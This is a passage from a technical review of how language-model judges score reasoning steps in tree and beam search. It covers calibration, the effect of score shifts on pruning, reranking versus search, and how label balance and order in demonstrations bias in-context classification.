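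The demonstrations do not always follow the rule. In a problem about CDs that cost 7 dollars each plus a single 4-dollar shipping charge, the chain wrongly adds 7 + 4 = 11 and then divides the 60-dollar bill by 11. Both steps get a B, although the division is wrong only because it uses the 11 from the earlier step.

Some of the commonsense verdicts look too strict. One demonstration rejects the statement that Robin Lehner is a hockey player because he is a goaltender, "which is different from a player". Another concerns a man who finds his lost appointment book after taking a shower. It rejects the statement that the answer must be a place where he could have put the book, because that leaves out the shower. A judge that copied these examples would reject true statements for being incomplete. Xie and colleagues report no comparison with other demonstrations, so it is unknown how the wording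 or the label balance affects C.

### How much did the judge add?

The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Codex solved 72.0% of them with one program per problem and 80.2% with the search. A majority vote over several programs raised accuracy to 80.4% without the search and 85.5% with it. These results are of historical interest only, because GPT-4 reached 92.0% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in the same paper.

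The search used far more computation than the baseline to gain 8.2 points. With k = 5 and n = 16, it generates and judges up to 80 candidates for every line of the program, while the baseline generates each line once. A six-line program could take 480 candidate lines and 480 calls to the judge. A later test with Llama-2 (13 billion parameters) was fairer because its baseline, a majority vote over multiple programs, used slightly more tokens than the search.

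| Task (Llama-2, 13B) | Baseline with majority vote | Tokens | Search | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.8% | 13,900 | 46.1% | 12,600 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 30.7% | 6,600 | 31.5% | 6,000 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 71.0% | 2,700 | 70.6% | 2,600 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 1,200 | 74.0% | 1,200 |

With similar compute, the search still gained 4.3 points on GSM8K, but it gained almost nothing on AQuA and scored slightly lower on both commonsense tasks.

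Xie and colleagues also ran the GSM8K search with Codex on each score alone, with accuracies of 74.5% and 77.1%. Their account of which is which is inconsistent. By the formula above, λ = 1 leaves only P. Where they discuss the results, however, they write that λ = 1 leaves only C and gives 74.5%. The appendix supports this reading, because it writes the combined score with the exponents the other way round, as C^λ × P^(1−λ). The figures therefore belong as follows:

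| What guides the search | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search, one program | 72.0% |
| C alone (the judge) | 74.5% |
| P alone (no judge) | 77.1% |
| Both, with λ = 0.5 | 80.2% |

Search without a judge produced 5.1 of the 8.2 points gained, and adding the judge produced the other 3.1. With about 1,300 problems, chance alone gives each figure an error of about one point, so the judge probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

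C alone did worse than P alone, which is odd because Xie and colleagues found that C was better at telling right from wrong among finished baseline solutions. Selection may explain this, since a search that picks the highest of 80 scores tends to pick candidates that the judge overrates. P could reduce this effect by favoring steps that the model is likely to write. They did not test this explanation.

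The search helped most on problems with long reasoning chains. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the GSM8K problems with the shortest programs and by 9.8 points on those with nine or more steps. On StrategyQA, the gain was 0.3 points for chains of fewer than four steps and 3.4 points for chains of five or more. Mistakes can build up over a longer chain, so a step judge has more to catch, but the search also has more rounds in which to choose.

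### Right and wrong chains, high and low scores

Xie and colleagues compared the scores of baseline solutions that reached the right answer with the scores of those that didn't. The scores differed clearly in arithmetic, but the difference was negligible in commonsense questions. Most of the low-scoring StrategyQA chains still reached the right answer, so a cutoff on the score would have discarded many good chains. Xie and colleagues discuss these results as calibration, but in this report's terms they measure discrimination.

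In one problem, two people use 1/4 and 1/2 of a 364-yard skein of yarn, and the task is to find how many yards they used in total. A program that computed the right answer, 273, still got low scores, which Xie and colleagues attribute to imperfect variable names. For instance, its variable "total_yards" holds 3/4, a fraction of the skein rather than a number of yards. Scores also tended to fall when a chain used hedged phrases such as "it seems". A neat argument that Freya cannot be a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, because she is Norse and they are Greek, scored well although the expected answer was yes.

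GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so Xie and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no score three times and averaged the results. In an arithmetic example with a faulty line followed by a harmless one, GPT-4 scored the faulty line lower than Codex did and the harmless line higher. But its three answers on the faulty line varied widely, and a handful of examples is too few to tell how often GPT-4 would do better than Codex.

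### Overconfident self-assessment

The level of such scores, as opposed to their order, came under closer examination in 2025. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a close relative of C: the probability of "True" when a model is asked to verify an answer. They paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, so about half the answers were right. The results for Llama-2-13B-Chat were:

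| Dataset | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.132 | 0.848 |
| WikiQA (facts) | 0.146 | 0.747 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.155 | 0.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.482 | 0.422 |

A plot of the scores against actual accuracy on SciQ shows that the model was overconfident, with its answers right less often than its scores implied. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.848. On CommonsenseQA, its ranking was worse than chance, and its calibration error was close to the 0.5 it would have had by giving every answer the same extreme score.

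These tests concern whole answers, and Chen, Hu and Hong apply the result to step scores by analogy. They also reran the beam search, with Xie's scoring, on Llama-2 chat models. Averaged over five tasks, the search scored 51.6% with the 7-billion-parameter model, against 49.6% for one ordinary chain of thought. The scores were 56.6% against 57.2% with the 13-billion-parameter model, and 68.3% against 68.2% with the 70-billion-parameter model. On the arithmetic problems in SVAMP, the search lowered accuracy at all three sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% there, about the same as the 51.6% from a similar search that chose among candidates at random.

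The rerun was not a full replication, because it sampled only three candidates per step, where Xie and colleagues had sampled 16 for each of five chains, and it used written steps instead of programs. It still suggests that the method depends on a large search, a suitable model or a structured format. As an alternative score, Chen, Hu and Hong trained a small predictor on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a step. Under the same search settings, the predictor raised the three averages to 53.3%, 58.7% and 71.5%.

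Studies of newer models also find that asking a model to verify its own finished answers often works poorly. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), the probability of "true" had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models that answered questions about tables. One of them, a Gemini model, reached 0.812 when it stated its confidence as a number instead. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many models put the probability near 1.0 whether the answer was right or wrong, which gives a search almost no basis for ranking candidates.

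P has a similar weakness. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on a model's own token probabilities becomes more overconfident at later steps, measured against whether the final answer is right. That part of the combined score may therefore also overrate chains late in the search.

### Averaging over several written analyses

Xie's judge picks its letter before it gives any reason. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. Its 7-billion-parameter process reward model first writes an analysis of the step, checking the earlier steps, the source of the numbers and the calculation. It then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct.

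A probability read after a written analysis shows little of the judge's uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that once a model's reasoning has named its answer, the token probabilities for the final choice are heavily biased. She and colleagues get some of the uncertainty back by sampling K separate analyses and averaging:

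R = (1/K) × [P(yes | analysis 1) + … + P(yes | analysis K)].

For each analysis, the method rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that they add up to 1. If four analyses give 0.98, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.96, each looks nearly certain on its own, but the average of 0.73 reflects their disagreement.

R-PRM's score on ProcessBench rose with the number of analyses per step, from 62.8 with two to 67.6 with four and 70.4 with ten, the default. A conventional PRM trained on the same human labels scored 58.5. R-PRM's gain over that PRM cannot be credited to averaging alone, because it comes from the whole design, including the training described below.

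One ProcessBench problem shows an error that a written analysis can catch. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not give another prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, since 91 = 7 × 13, but the solution notes only that 19 is prime, then moves on to 23 and stops there. Two PRMs that score steps directly gave the step about 23 scores of 0.99 and 0.86. The step's claim about 23 is true, but the solution never reversed 19. R-PRM's analysis identified that the smaller primes had not been properly checked, and its score was 0.05.

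To train R-PRM, She et al. had a larger model write analyses of human-labeled steps and kept the analyses whose verdict matched the label. They then trained R-PRM further to favor analyses that led to the right verdict. This second round raised its overall ProcessBench score from 65.2 to 70.4 but also made it a stricter judge. On the olympiad problems, the share of flawed solutions in which R-PRM found the first wrong step rose from 48.6% to 60.2%, while the share of fully correct solutions it recognized as correct fell from 77.3% to 67.8%.

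She and colleagues also used R-PRM to guide a search that generated eight candidates for each step and kept only the best. Average accuracy over six sets of math problems was 49.4%, compared with 41.0% for a single attempt and 48.0% for a majority vote over eight complete solutions. The search needs ten written analyses per candidate, or 80 for every step it adds, which is a lot of computation for a gain of 1.4 points over a simple vote.

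## When lower scores remove a correct path from a search

A judge can start to give every candidate lower scores, for example because a developer has added low-scoring demonstrations to its prompt. Whether the search then loses a correct path depends on how the program uses the scores.

Odds make this easy to work out. A score s has odds of s / (1 − s), so a score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose something in the prompt makes NO four times as likely relative to YES, whatever the step. This divides every candidate's odds by 4, and the new score is

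s′ = s / (s + 4(1 − s)).

| Score before | Score after | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 45% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 32% |

The candidates stay in the same order, so a program that keeps the three best still keeps the same three. A program with a cutoff of 0.55 now drops the candidates that originally scored 0.80 and 0.60, both of which it used to keep. Only a candidate that would originally have scored above 0.83 still passes. The crossword search in Tree of Thoughts used this kind of cutoff, since it abandoned a branch after a single judgment of "impossible".

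Dropping the two candidates is a mistake only if the old scores were closer to the truth. If the first candidate leads to the answer 80% of the time, the program has thrown away a good path. If the old scores were too high, 0.50 may be the better estimate, and the developer should reconsider the cutoff.

### When the order changes as well

On a coarse scale, a drop in scores can create ties. Suppose the judge must answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the value nearest to its underlying score. Before the shift, it gives the 0.80 candidate a 1 and the 0.60 candidate a 0.5. Afterwards the underlying scores are 0.50 and 0.27, so both candidates get 0.5, and the program must choose between them by list order or at random. The same shift can also break a tie. Candidates at 0.95 and 0.80 both got a 1 before, but now they get 1 and 0.5. The drop does the most damage when scores were already low and now collect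 at the bottom of the scale.

Tied low scores can mislead a search even when the judge makes no errors. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, examined 25 database questions that a tree search got wrong and a simpler method got right, even though the search's simulated judge had access to the correct answers. In 12 of them, the search picked the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. This could happen early on, when the search had not yet found any correct query and every step scored 0.

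Multiplying step scores creates a different problem, because a general fall in scores lowers a chain's product once for each step. A chain of five steps, each scored 0.90, has a product of 0.59, and a chain of two steps, each scored 0.75, has a product of 0.56, so the longer chain leads. After the shift, each step scores 0.69 in the longer chain and 0.43 in the shorter one. The products are then 0.16 and 0.18, so the shorter chain leads. This matters when a program compares finished chains with unfinished ones, or branches at different depths. Using the geometric mean of the step scores (the nth root of the product of n scores) would keep the longer chain ahead in both cases.

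The order can also change when a program combines the judge's score C with the generation probability P, as the self-evaluation search does:

| Candidate | P | C before | P × C before | C after | P × C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.123 |

The shift moves A ahead of B because low scores lose a larger share of their value than high ones. The ratio of A's C value to B's rises from 1.33 to 1.83, which outweighs B's 1.5-fold advantage in P. A judge therefore has more influence on the combined score when it is stricter and less when it is more lenient. If the judge is right to prefer A, the change helps the search.

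### Survival over several steps

Many searches judge a chain after every step, so a correct chain has to pass several times. If the judge rejects each correct step with probability f, independently of the other steps, and every rejection is final, a correct chain of n steps survives with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False rejections per step | Five-step chain survives | Ten-step chain survives |
|---|---|---|
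| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.03 |

However, these rejections are probably not independent, because a judge that misreads a variable name at one step will probably misread it at the next. Suppose nothing in half of all correct chains confuses the judge, so it rejects none of their steps, but it rejects 60% of the steps in the other half. It still rejects 30% of first steps on average, but about 51% of the chains survive five steps, compared with 17% under independence.

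Having several correct chains also helps less when the judge's errors are shared. If there are three correct chains and each has a 17% chance of surviving, the search has a 42% chance of keeping at least one when the errors are independent. If the same feature of the problem causes the judge to misjudge all three, that chance falls towards 17%.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) assume independent random errors in part of their analysis but note that a judge's systematic errors may be correlated across similar partial chains. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler setting, with small models they trained to walk through trees. The chance of handling every branch correctly fell roughly as expected if errors were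 independent, except at 128 branches, where they attribute the difference to correlated errors.

### What a false acceptance costs

Some strictness is useful because a search can keep only a limited number of chains. Each dead end it keeps uses computation and may push out a good chain, so a developer can't prevent the loss of correct paths simply by telling the judge to accept nearly everything.

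The risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a search keeps only the top candidate, and one candidate can reach the answer while 15 cannot. If each dead end has a 5% chance of outscoring the good candidate, independently of the others, the chance that at least one outscores it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Joo and Klabjan analyze mathematically how picking the highest of many noisy scores favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Keeping more candidates reduces the risk, because several dead ends must then outscore the good candidate to remove it. If the search keeps five candidates, the chance of losing the good one in this example is about 0.06%, though correlated errors would raise it.

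Which of the two errors is worse also depends on what happens after the judge accepts or rejects a solution. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for writing olympiad proofs in which the judge decides when to stop. If the judge accepts an invalid proof, work on the problem ends, but after a rejection the search can continue. The system therefore accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments, eight from each of two versions of the model, are positive. Even if each judgment independently had a 95% chance of being positive for a correct proof, all 16 would be positive only 44% of the time. Adding eight judgments from a third, more lenient version would have removed only two more of the accepted proofs, and both were correct.

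### Averaged verdicts in a search over websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o carry out tasks on simulated websites, such as finding the cheapest red Toyota. The search tries clicks and other actions, and can return to an earlier page and try something else. GPT-4o also acts as the judge. It looks at screenshots of the pages visited so far and decides between three verdicts:

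| Verdict | Score |
|---|---|
| The task is complete | 1 |
| Not complete, but on the way to success | 0.5 |
| Failure | 0 |

The program samples 20 verdicts, each given after written reasoning, and averages their scores. A single verdict can have one of three scores, while the average of 20 can have one of 41, so ties are less common. An answer in the wrong format counts as 0. If the judge finds a page promising all 20 times but formats four answers incorrectly, those errors alone lower the score from 0.5 to 0.4.

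The program always continues from the page with the highest priority. New pages enter the queue with the score of the page they came from, and the judge scores them only when the search reaches them. A low score therefore moves all the next steps from a page towards the back of the queue. They stay in the queue, but the search explores at most 20 pages before each decision and may never reach them. A general fall in scores mainly makes the search run longer, because it stops early only if a score reaches a set threshold. A general rise can make it stop on the wrong page.

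On 200 tasks with screenshots, the judge made a large difference:

| Source of the scores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1 sample | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker model, 20 samples | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 samples | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 samples | 37.0% |
| The true result of the task | 43.5% |

Taking more samples from the same judge raised the success rate by 8.5 points, which Koh and colleagues attribute to less noise in the scores. A better judge might exceed the 43.5% reached by scoring with the true result, because the true result gives no credit for partial progress.

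They did not test other values for the middle verdict, but *FineVerify* (2026) did, in a system that checks finished answers to research questions one sub-question at a time. A claim can be contradicted (0), supported (1) or not found. With GPT-5-mini on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, accuracy was 60.5% when "not found" counted as 0, 61.0% when it counted as 0.5 and 50.5% when it counted as 1. A second model and a second dataset gave the same pattern with smaller drops. Counting missing evidence as success lowered accuracy, while choosing between 0 and 0.5 made little difference, but this may not hold for partial chains, where missing evidence is normal.

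### Scoring the change from the previous step

A judge can also score how much a step improved the chain. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, use this in a search that answers questions by looking up several facts in turn under a fixed budget. Each partial chain has a value from 1 to 10, and the starting question has a value of 1. After each step, the judge gives a whole number from −4 to +4, and the program adds it to the value of the parent, the chain before that step:

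new value = parent's value + change, kept between 1 and 10.

If the value is 8 or above, the program prompts the model to answer. Below 8, the model continues along the same line if the value rose and tries a different line if it did not. This is meant to counter overconfidence, since models tend to give high absolute scores to mediocre reasoning. The prompt also includes instructions for the judge to "be harsh" and to deduct at least one point for a step without meaningful gain.

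With relative scores, a constant bias adds up. Four good steps worth +2 each take a chain from 1 to 9, past the 8 at which the model answers. If the judge gives one point too few each time, the same four steps take it only to 5, and it needs three more steps to reach 8. A misjudged step also affects every later value on that branch. Siblings share a parent, however, so an error in the parent's value does not change their order unless one of them reaches the end of the scale.

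The program divides the values by 10 and chooses which chain to continue at random, with probabilities proportional to

value^(1/r),

where r is the share of the budget that remains. With the full budget, r = 1. If only two chains are available, with values of 0.8 and 0.6, the better one has a 57% chance of selection, which rises to 76% when a quarter of the budget is left. If both values are 0.2 lower, the chances are 60% and 84%. A fall of equal size in every value thus makes the search concentrate more on its current favorite, although no chain falls below a cutoff.

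Li and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and measured the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four question sets:

| Version | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Separate complete attempts, with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree search, next chain chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree search with the judge's values | 30.9% |
| Tree search with values and the budget rule | 38.8% |

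Without a judge, the tree search did worse than separate attempts. The judge added 9.4 points and the budget rule another 7.9. But no version replaced relative scores with absolute ones, so the experiment does not show whether relative scoring reduces overconfidence or improves the search. The instruction to be harsh may also have helped.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, prune steps by similarity and rank instead of a score cutoff. Their program measures how similar the proposed next steps are. If they are near-duplicates, it keeps only the highest-ranked few; otherwise it keeps them all. If scores fall generally but their order stays the same, the program keeps the same steps, and any correct step it discards probably has a close copy among those it keeps. When they added this rule to a beam search with Qwen3-32B and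 a process reward model, the search used about a quarter fewer tokens on school arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.5%. With a smaller Llama model, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.0%.

### How accurate must the judge be?

Reranking is the simplest alternative to a tree search. The model writes several complete solutions and the judge picks the best. Because the judge sees only complete solutions, it cannot prune a chain halfway. A tree search has to do better than reranking to justify its extra computation.

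Chen and colleagues compared the two on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and on questions that a model must turn into database queries (Spider and Bird). CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs. To score an unfinished program, their tree search had the model complete it several times and used the highest score among the completions. In preliminary tests, models had struggled to judge partial programs directly.

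One experiment controlled the judge's accuracy by simulating it from the correct answers. With probability τ, the simulated judge returned the true score s; otherwise it returned 1 − s. Tree search did worse than reranking when τ was 0.8 or less. At 0.9, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform reranking.

If s is either 0 or 1, a simulated judge with 90% accuracy (τ = 0.9) scores a correct program strictly above a wrong one in 81% of pairs, ties them in 18% and reverses them in 1%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The simulation makes false rejections and false acceptances equally likely, so it can't show which did more harm. Its errors are also random, while a real judge may repeat the same error on similar programs.

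Tests with real judges were less favorable to tree search. In the table, the judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scored the correct program above the wrong one:

| Task and judge | Judge's accuracy | Reranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| Spider, GPT-3.5 with program output | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Spider, perfect judge | – | 71.0% | 76.2% |
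| Bird, GPT-3.5 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Bird, GPT-3.5 with program output | 89.2% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Bird, perfect judge | – | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 72.1% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 with program output | 76.5% | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| GSM8K, perfect judge | – | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Running each program and showing the judge the output raised its accuracy to about 90% on the database tasks, but tree search did no better than reranking. Tree search had a statistically significant lead only with the perfect judge on Spider. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues ran tree search on only 100 problems because it was slow. On Bird, it took 263 seconds per question with the improved GPT-3.5 judge, compared with 18 for reranking.

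They also examined questions that reranking solved and tree search did not, using their strongest judge for each task. On Spider, the judge scored a wrong query above the correct one in 17 of 28 cases, and in the other 11 the search ended before it found a correct query. Wrong partial programs with high scores were especially damaging because the search committed to them and explored little else. GPT-4-Turbo reached 93.8% accuracy on GSM8K pairs, above the apparent threshold, but they left it out of the full searches because of its cost.

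The 90% threshold does not always hold. Koh and colleagues compared their website search with reranking, using the same judge for both. Reranking leveled off at 30% after about seven complete attempts, while the search reached 32% with about as much computation as five attempts and 37% with its full budget. The search may do better because it carries out each action, so its judge can use the resulting page as real evidence about unfinished work.

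The accuracy a judge needs also depends on the baseline. In *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, a simulation of choosing among complete candidates showed clear improvements once the judge ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly. The baseline there was using no judge, which is much easier to beat than reranking.

A better proposer is of little use if the judge can't pick out its better suggestions. In Mendes and Ritter's WebShop tests, a better judge helped much more than a better proposer. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the proposer lowered the success rate by 0.6 points with the small Llama judge and raised it by 0.2 points with GPT-4o as the judge.

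### JETTS: good at finished answers, weaker on unfinished ones

Chen and colleagues' main experiments had the judge score completed programs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested judges on unfinished answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers ten judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to evaluate text. In its beam search, each line of a solution is a step. The judge ranks ten partial solutions, and the search keeps the top five and continues each in two ways. Under the prompt, the judge assesses a partial answer's "correctness and promise of leading to a correct final solution", so its ranking combines the two.

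JETTS measures how much of the possible improvement a judge achieves:

h = (accuracy with the judge − accuracy without search) / (accuracy with perfect choices − accuracy without search).

If a model solves 60% of problems alone and would solve 80% with perfect choices, a judge that raises the share solved to 63% has h = 0.15. A negative h means the model solved fewer problems with the judge than alone.

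| Evaluator | Reranking finished answers | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Process reward model, 7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The two largest judges in the table beat the best outcome reward model at reranking, but in beam search they trailed a process reward model that was trained on steps and is a tenth of their size. A judge's reranking and beam search scores are not directly comparable, because reranking also includes instruction following. Comparisons between models within the beam search column are fair.

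The judges' unfamiliarity with partial answers explains only part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues also had the model complete each partial solution before giving it to the judge. This helped seven of the ten judges on mathematics and slightly hurt the other three, while on code it helped five and hurt five. Judges that were good at ranking finished answers tended to benefit, while weaker ones did better with the shorter, unfinished text.

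Nearly all the judges ranked the partial solutions by comparing them in pairs, so a general fall in their scores could not have caused these results. The benchmark tested individual scoring only on finished answers. When the judges rated ten answers from 1 to 5, they often gave a large share of them a 4 or 5, and the most lenient judge gave all ten the same high score. The result could then be very poor or nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied answers the program picked. For judges like these, a moderate fall in scores could help by separating answers clustered at the top of the scale. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem but needs 45 comparisons for ten answers, while individual rating needs ten calls.

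### More search with an imperfect judge

Training a judge on steps does not guarantee a better search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared searches guided by trained judges with repeated sampling, which generates many complete solutions. The guided searches did better at small sample sizes, but their advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, until repeated sampling overtook them. With more samples, a search has more good chains to find, but also more dead ends that a judge might overrate.

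*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) likewise found that tree search did no better than picking the best of N finished solutions, even though it used more computation. The process reward model estimated the chance of success poorly and became less reliable as chains grew longer. Methods that relied on its score being accurate at every step did worst. Among the tree searches, one of the best used only the scores of finished solutions, and another kept paths with low-scoring steps if they led to higher scores later.

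Joo and Klabjan tried to make the search less sensitive to such errors without changing the judge. Their program chooses partial chains that score well and differ from one another, so chains that share a misleading feature are less likely to fill every place in the search. It improved on ordinary search with a process reward model by 17% to 35% on average and gave the best result in 14 of 16 settings. This suggests that the ordinary search had been discarding useful chains with slightly lower scores, though the gain could also come from variety itself.

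The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends tree search mainly for tasks that have either a dependable check on the final answer, such as unit tests for code, or a judge that very reliably separates good reasoning chains from bad ones.

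## How the labels of examples shift a model's answers

A judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" is doing text classification. Most of what researchers know about how examples in the prompt shift a model's answers comes from simpler classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They first measured these shifts in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The early studies found large effects, but only some of them appear in newer models.

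### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (*Calibrate Before Use*, 2021) gave GPT-3 four film reviews labeled "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label a new one. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

To find the cause, they varied the number and order of positive and negative examples in the prompt and counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a test set with equal numbers of both. The model gave the more common label in the prompt far too often, which they call majority label bias. It also favored labels near the end of the prompt, which they call recency bias. For example, the model mostly answered "Negative" when the prompt had two positive examples followed by two negative ones.

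The bias toward the most common label and the bias toward the last example's label can favor different answers. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative", although the label counts alone would suggest a shift toward "Positive".

When the prompt contained a single example, GPT-3 often repeated its label. On DBPedia, a collection of texts on 14 topics, the small version's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The model also copied answers on factual questions, where 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time.

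The third bias, toward words that are common in the training text, can occur without any demonstrations. On DBPedia, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally frequent. A judge's verdict words also differ in how common they are, so choosing "incorrect" or "impossible" as a label may affect the label prior even in a prompt with no examples.

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually produced a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability for most reviews. It still separated positive reviews from negative ones well, so moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

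### Correct labels or the right mix of labels?

Demonstrations show a model which labels exist, how often each occurs and which inputs they belong to. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated these kinds of information by replacing the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models.

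The random labels came in roughly equal proportions. When Min and colleagues instead drew them in the proportions of the real data, the drop in performance shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL, a smaller model trained to use examples. The mix of labels therefore seems to carry some information even when individual labels are wrong, though the effect is modest. When the models predicted the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points.

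These results suggest that one wrong verdict among a judge's demonstrations, such as the doubtful "likely" for 5, 6, 6 in the Game of 24 prompt, may do little harm. But GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks when every label was wrong, and nearly 14 points on one set of financial news even with random labels. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversed labels lowered performance substantially.

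Their explanation is that the models had already learned the tasks from their training text, and the demonstrations mainly prompted them to use that knowledge. This probably holds for film reviews, but it is less likely to hold for a custom rule like the one in Xie's prompts, which accept a step if its only error is carried over from an earlier step. A model can learn that rule only from the prompt, so wrong verdicts in the examples should do more harm.

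### The same examples in a different order

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested the same two positive and two negative reviews as examples in all 24 orders, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the failing prompts produced one label far too often, so balanced examples don't guarantee balanced answers.

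Recency bias doesn't explain why the order of examples changes accuracy, because the same label patterns didn't fail in every model. Lu and colleagues compared the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative labels and found that the best pattern differed from model to model. One order of the examples scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. A rule such as "end with a positive example" would not have carried over from one model to the other.

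Larger models' accuracy varied less on some tasks. On film reviews, accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 points with the 175-billion-parameter version. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, the larger version's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues had the model generate unlabeled test inputs and chose the order of examples that spread its answers most evenly over the labels. This and a related method improved results by a relative 13% on average. But an even spread may be the wrong target for a step judge. If 80% of the steps in a search are correct, a good judge should accept about 80% of them, while this method would lead to a prompt that accepts half.

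### What newer models show

The effect of order is smaller in more recent tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Order Matters*, 2025) tested ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged about 2.0 points from reordering the examples and 2.3 from replacing them with a different set. GPT-5 Nano was no steadier than average, at 2.3 points for reordering. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the wrong answers tended to match the last label.

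Two Qwen2.5 models showed the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added one labeled example to a fixed set and measured how the label prior changed. Overall, the models' answers shifted away from the added example's label. This effect faded as the number of demonstrations grew from 3 to 20.

Tan and colleagues also found that some examples moved the prior more than others. They define the surprise of an example as

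surprise = −log P(label | input, earlier examples).

A label has a surprise of 0.11 if the model had given it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model had given it 0.1. Among examples with the same label, more surprising ones tended to move the prior further towards that label. If judges behave the same way, a demonstration that rejects a plausible-looking step will make the judge stricter than one that rejects 4 × 3 = 11 would, even though a count of the labels treats the two the same.

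Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran the broadest test of label balance in *Beyond Performance*, using 197 two-label tasks. They gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight demonstrations, with labels split from 4–4 to 8–0. Average bias and performance hardly changed until the split reached 7–1 or 8–0. The instruction-tuned versions were even less sensitive to the split.

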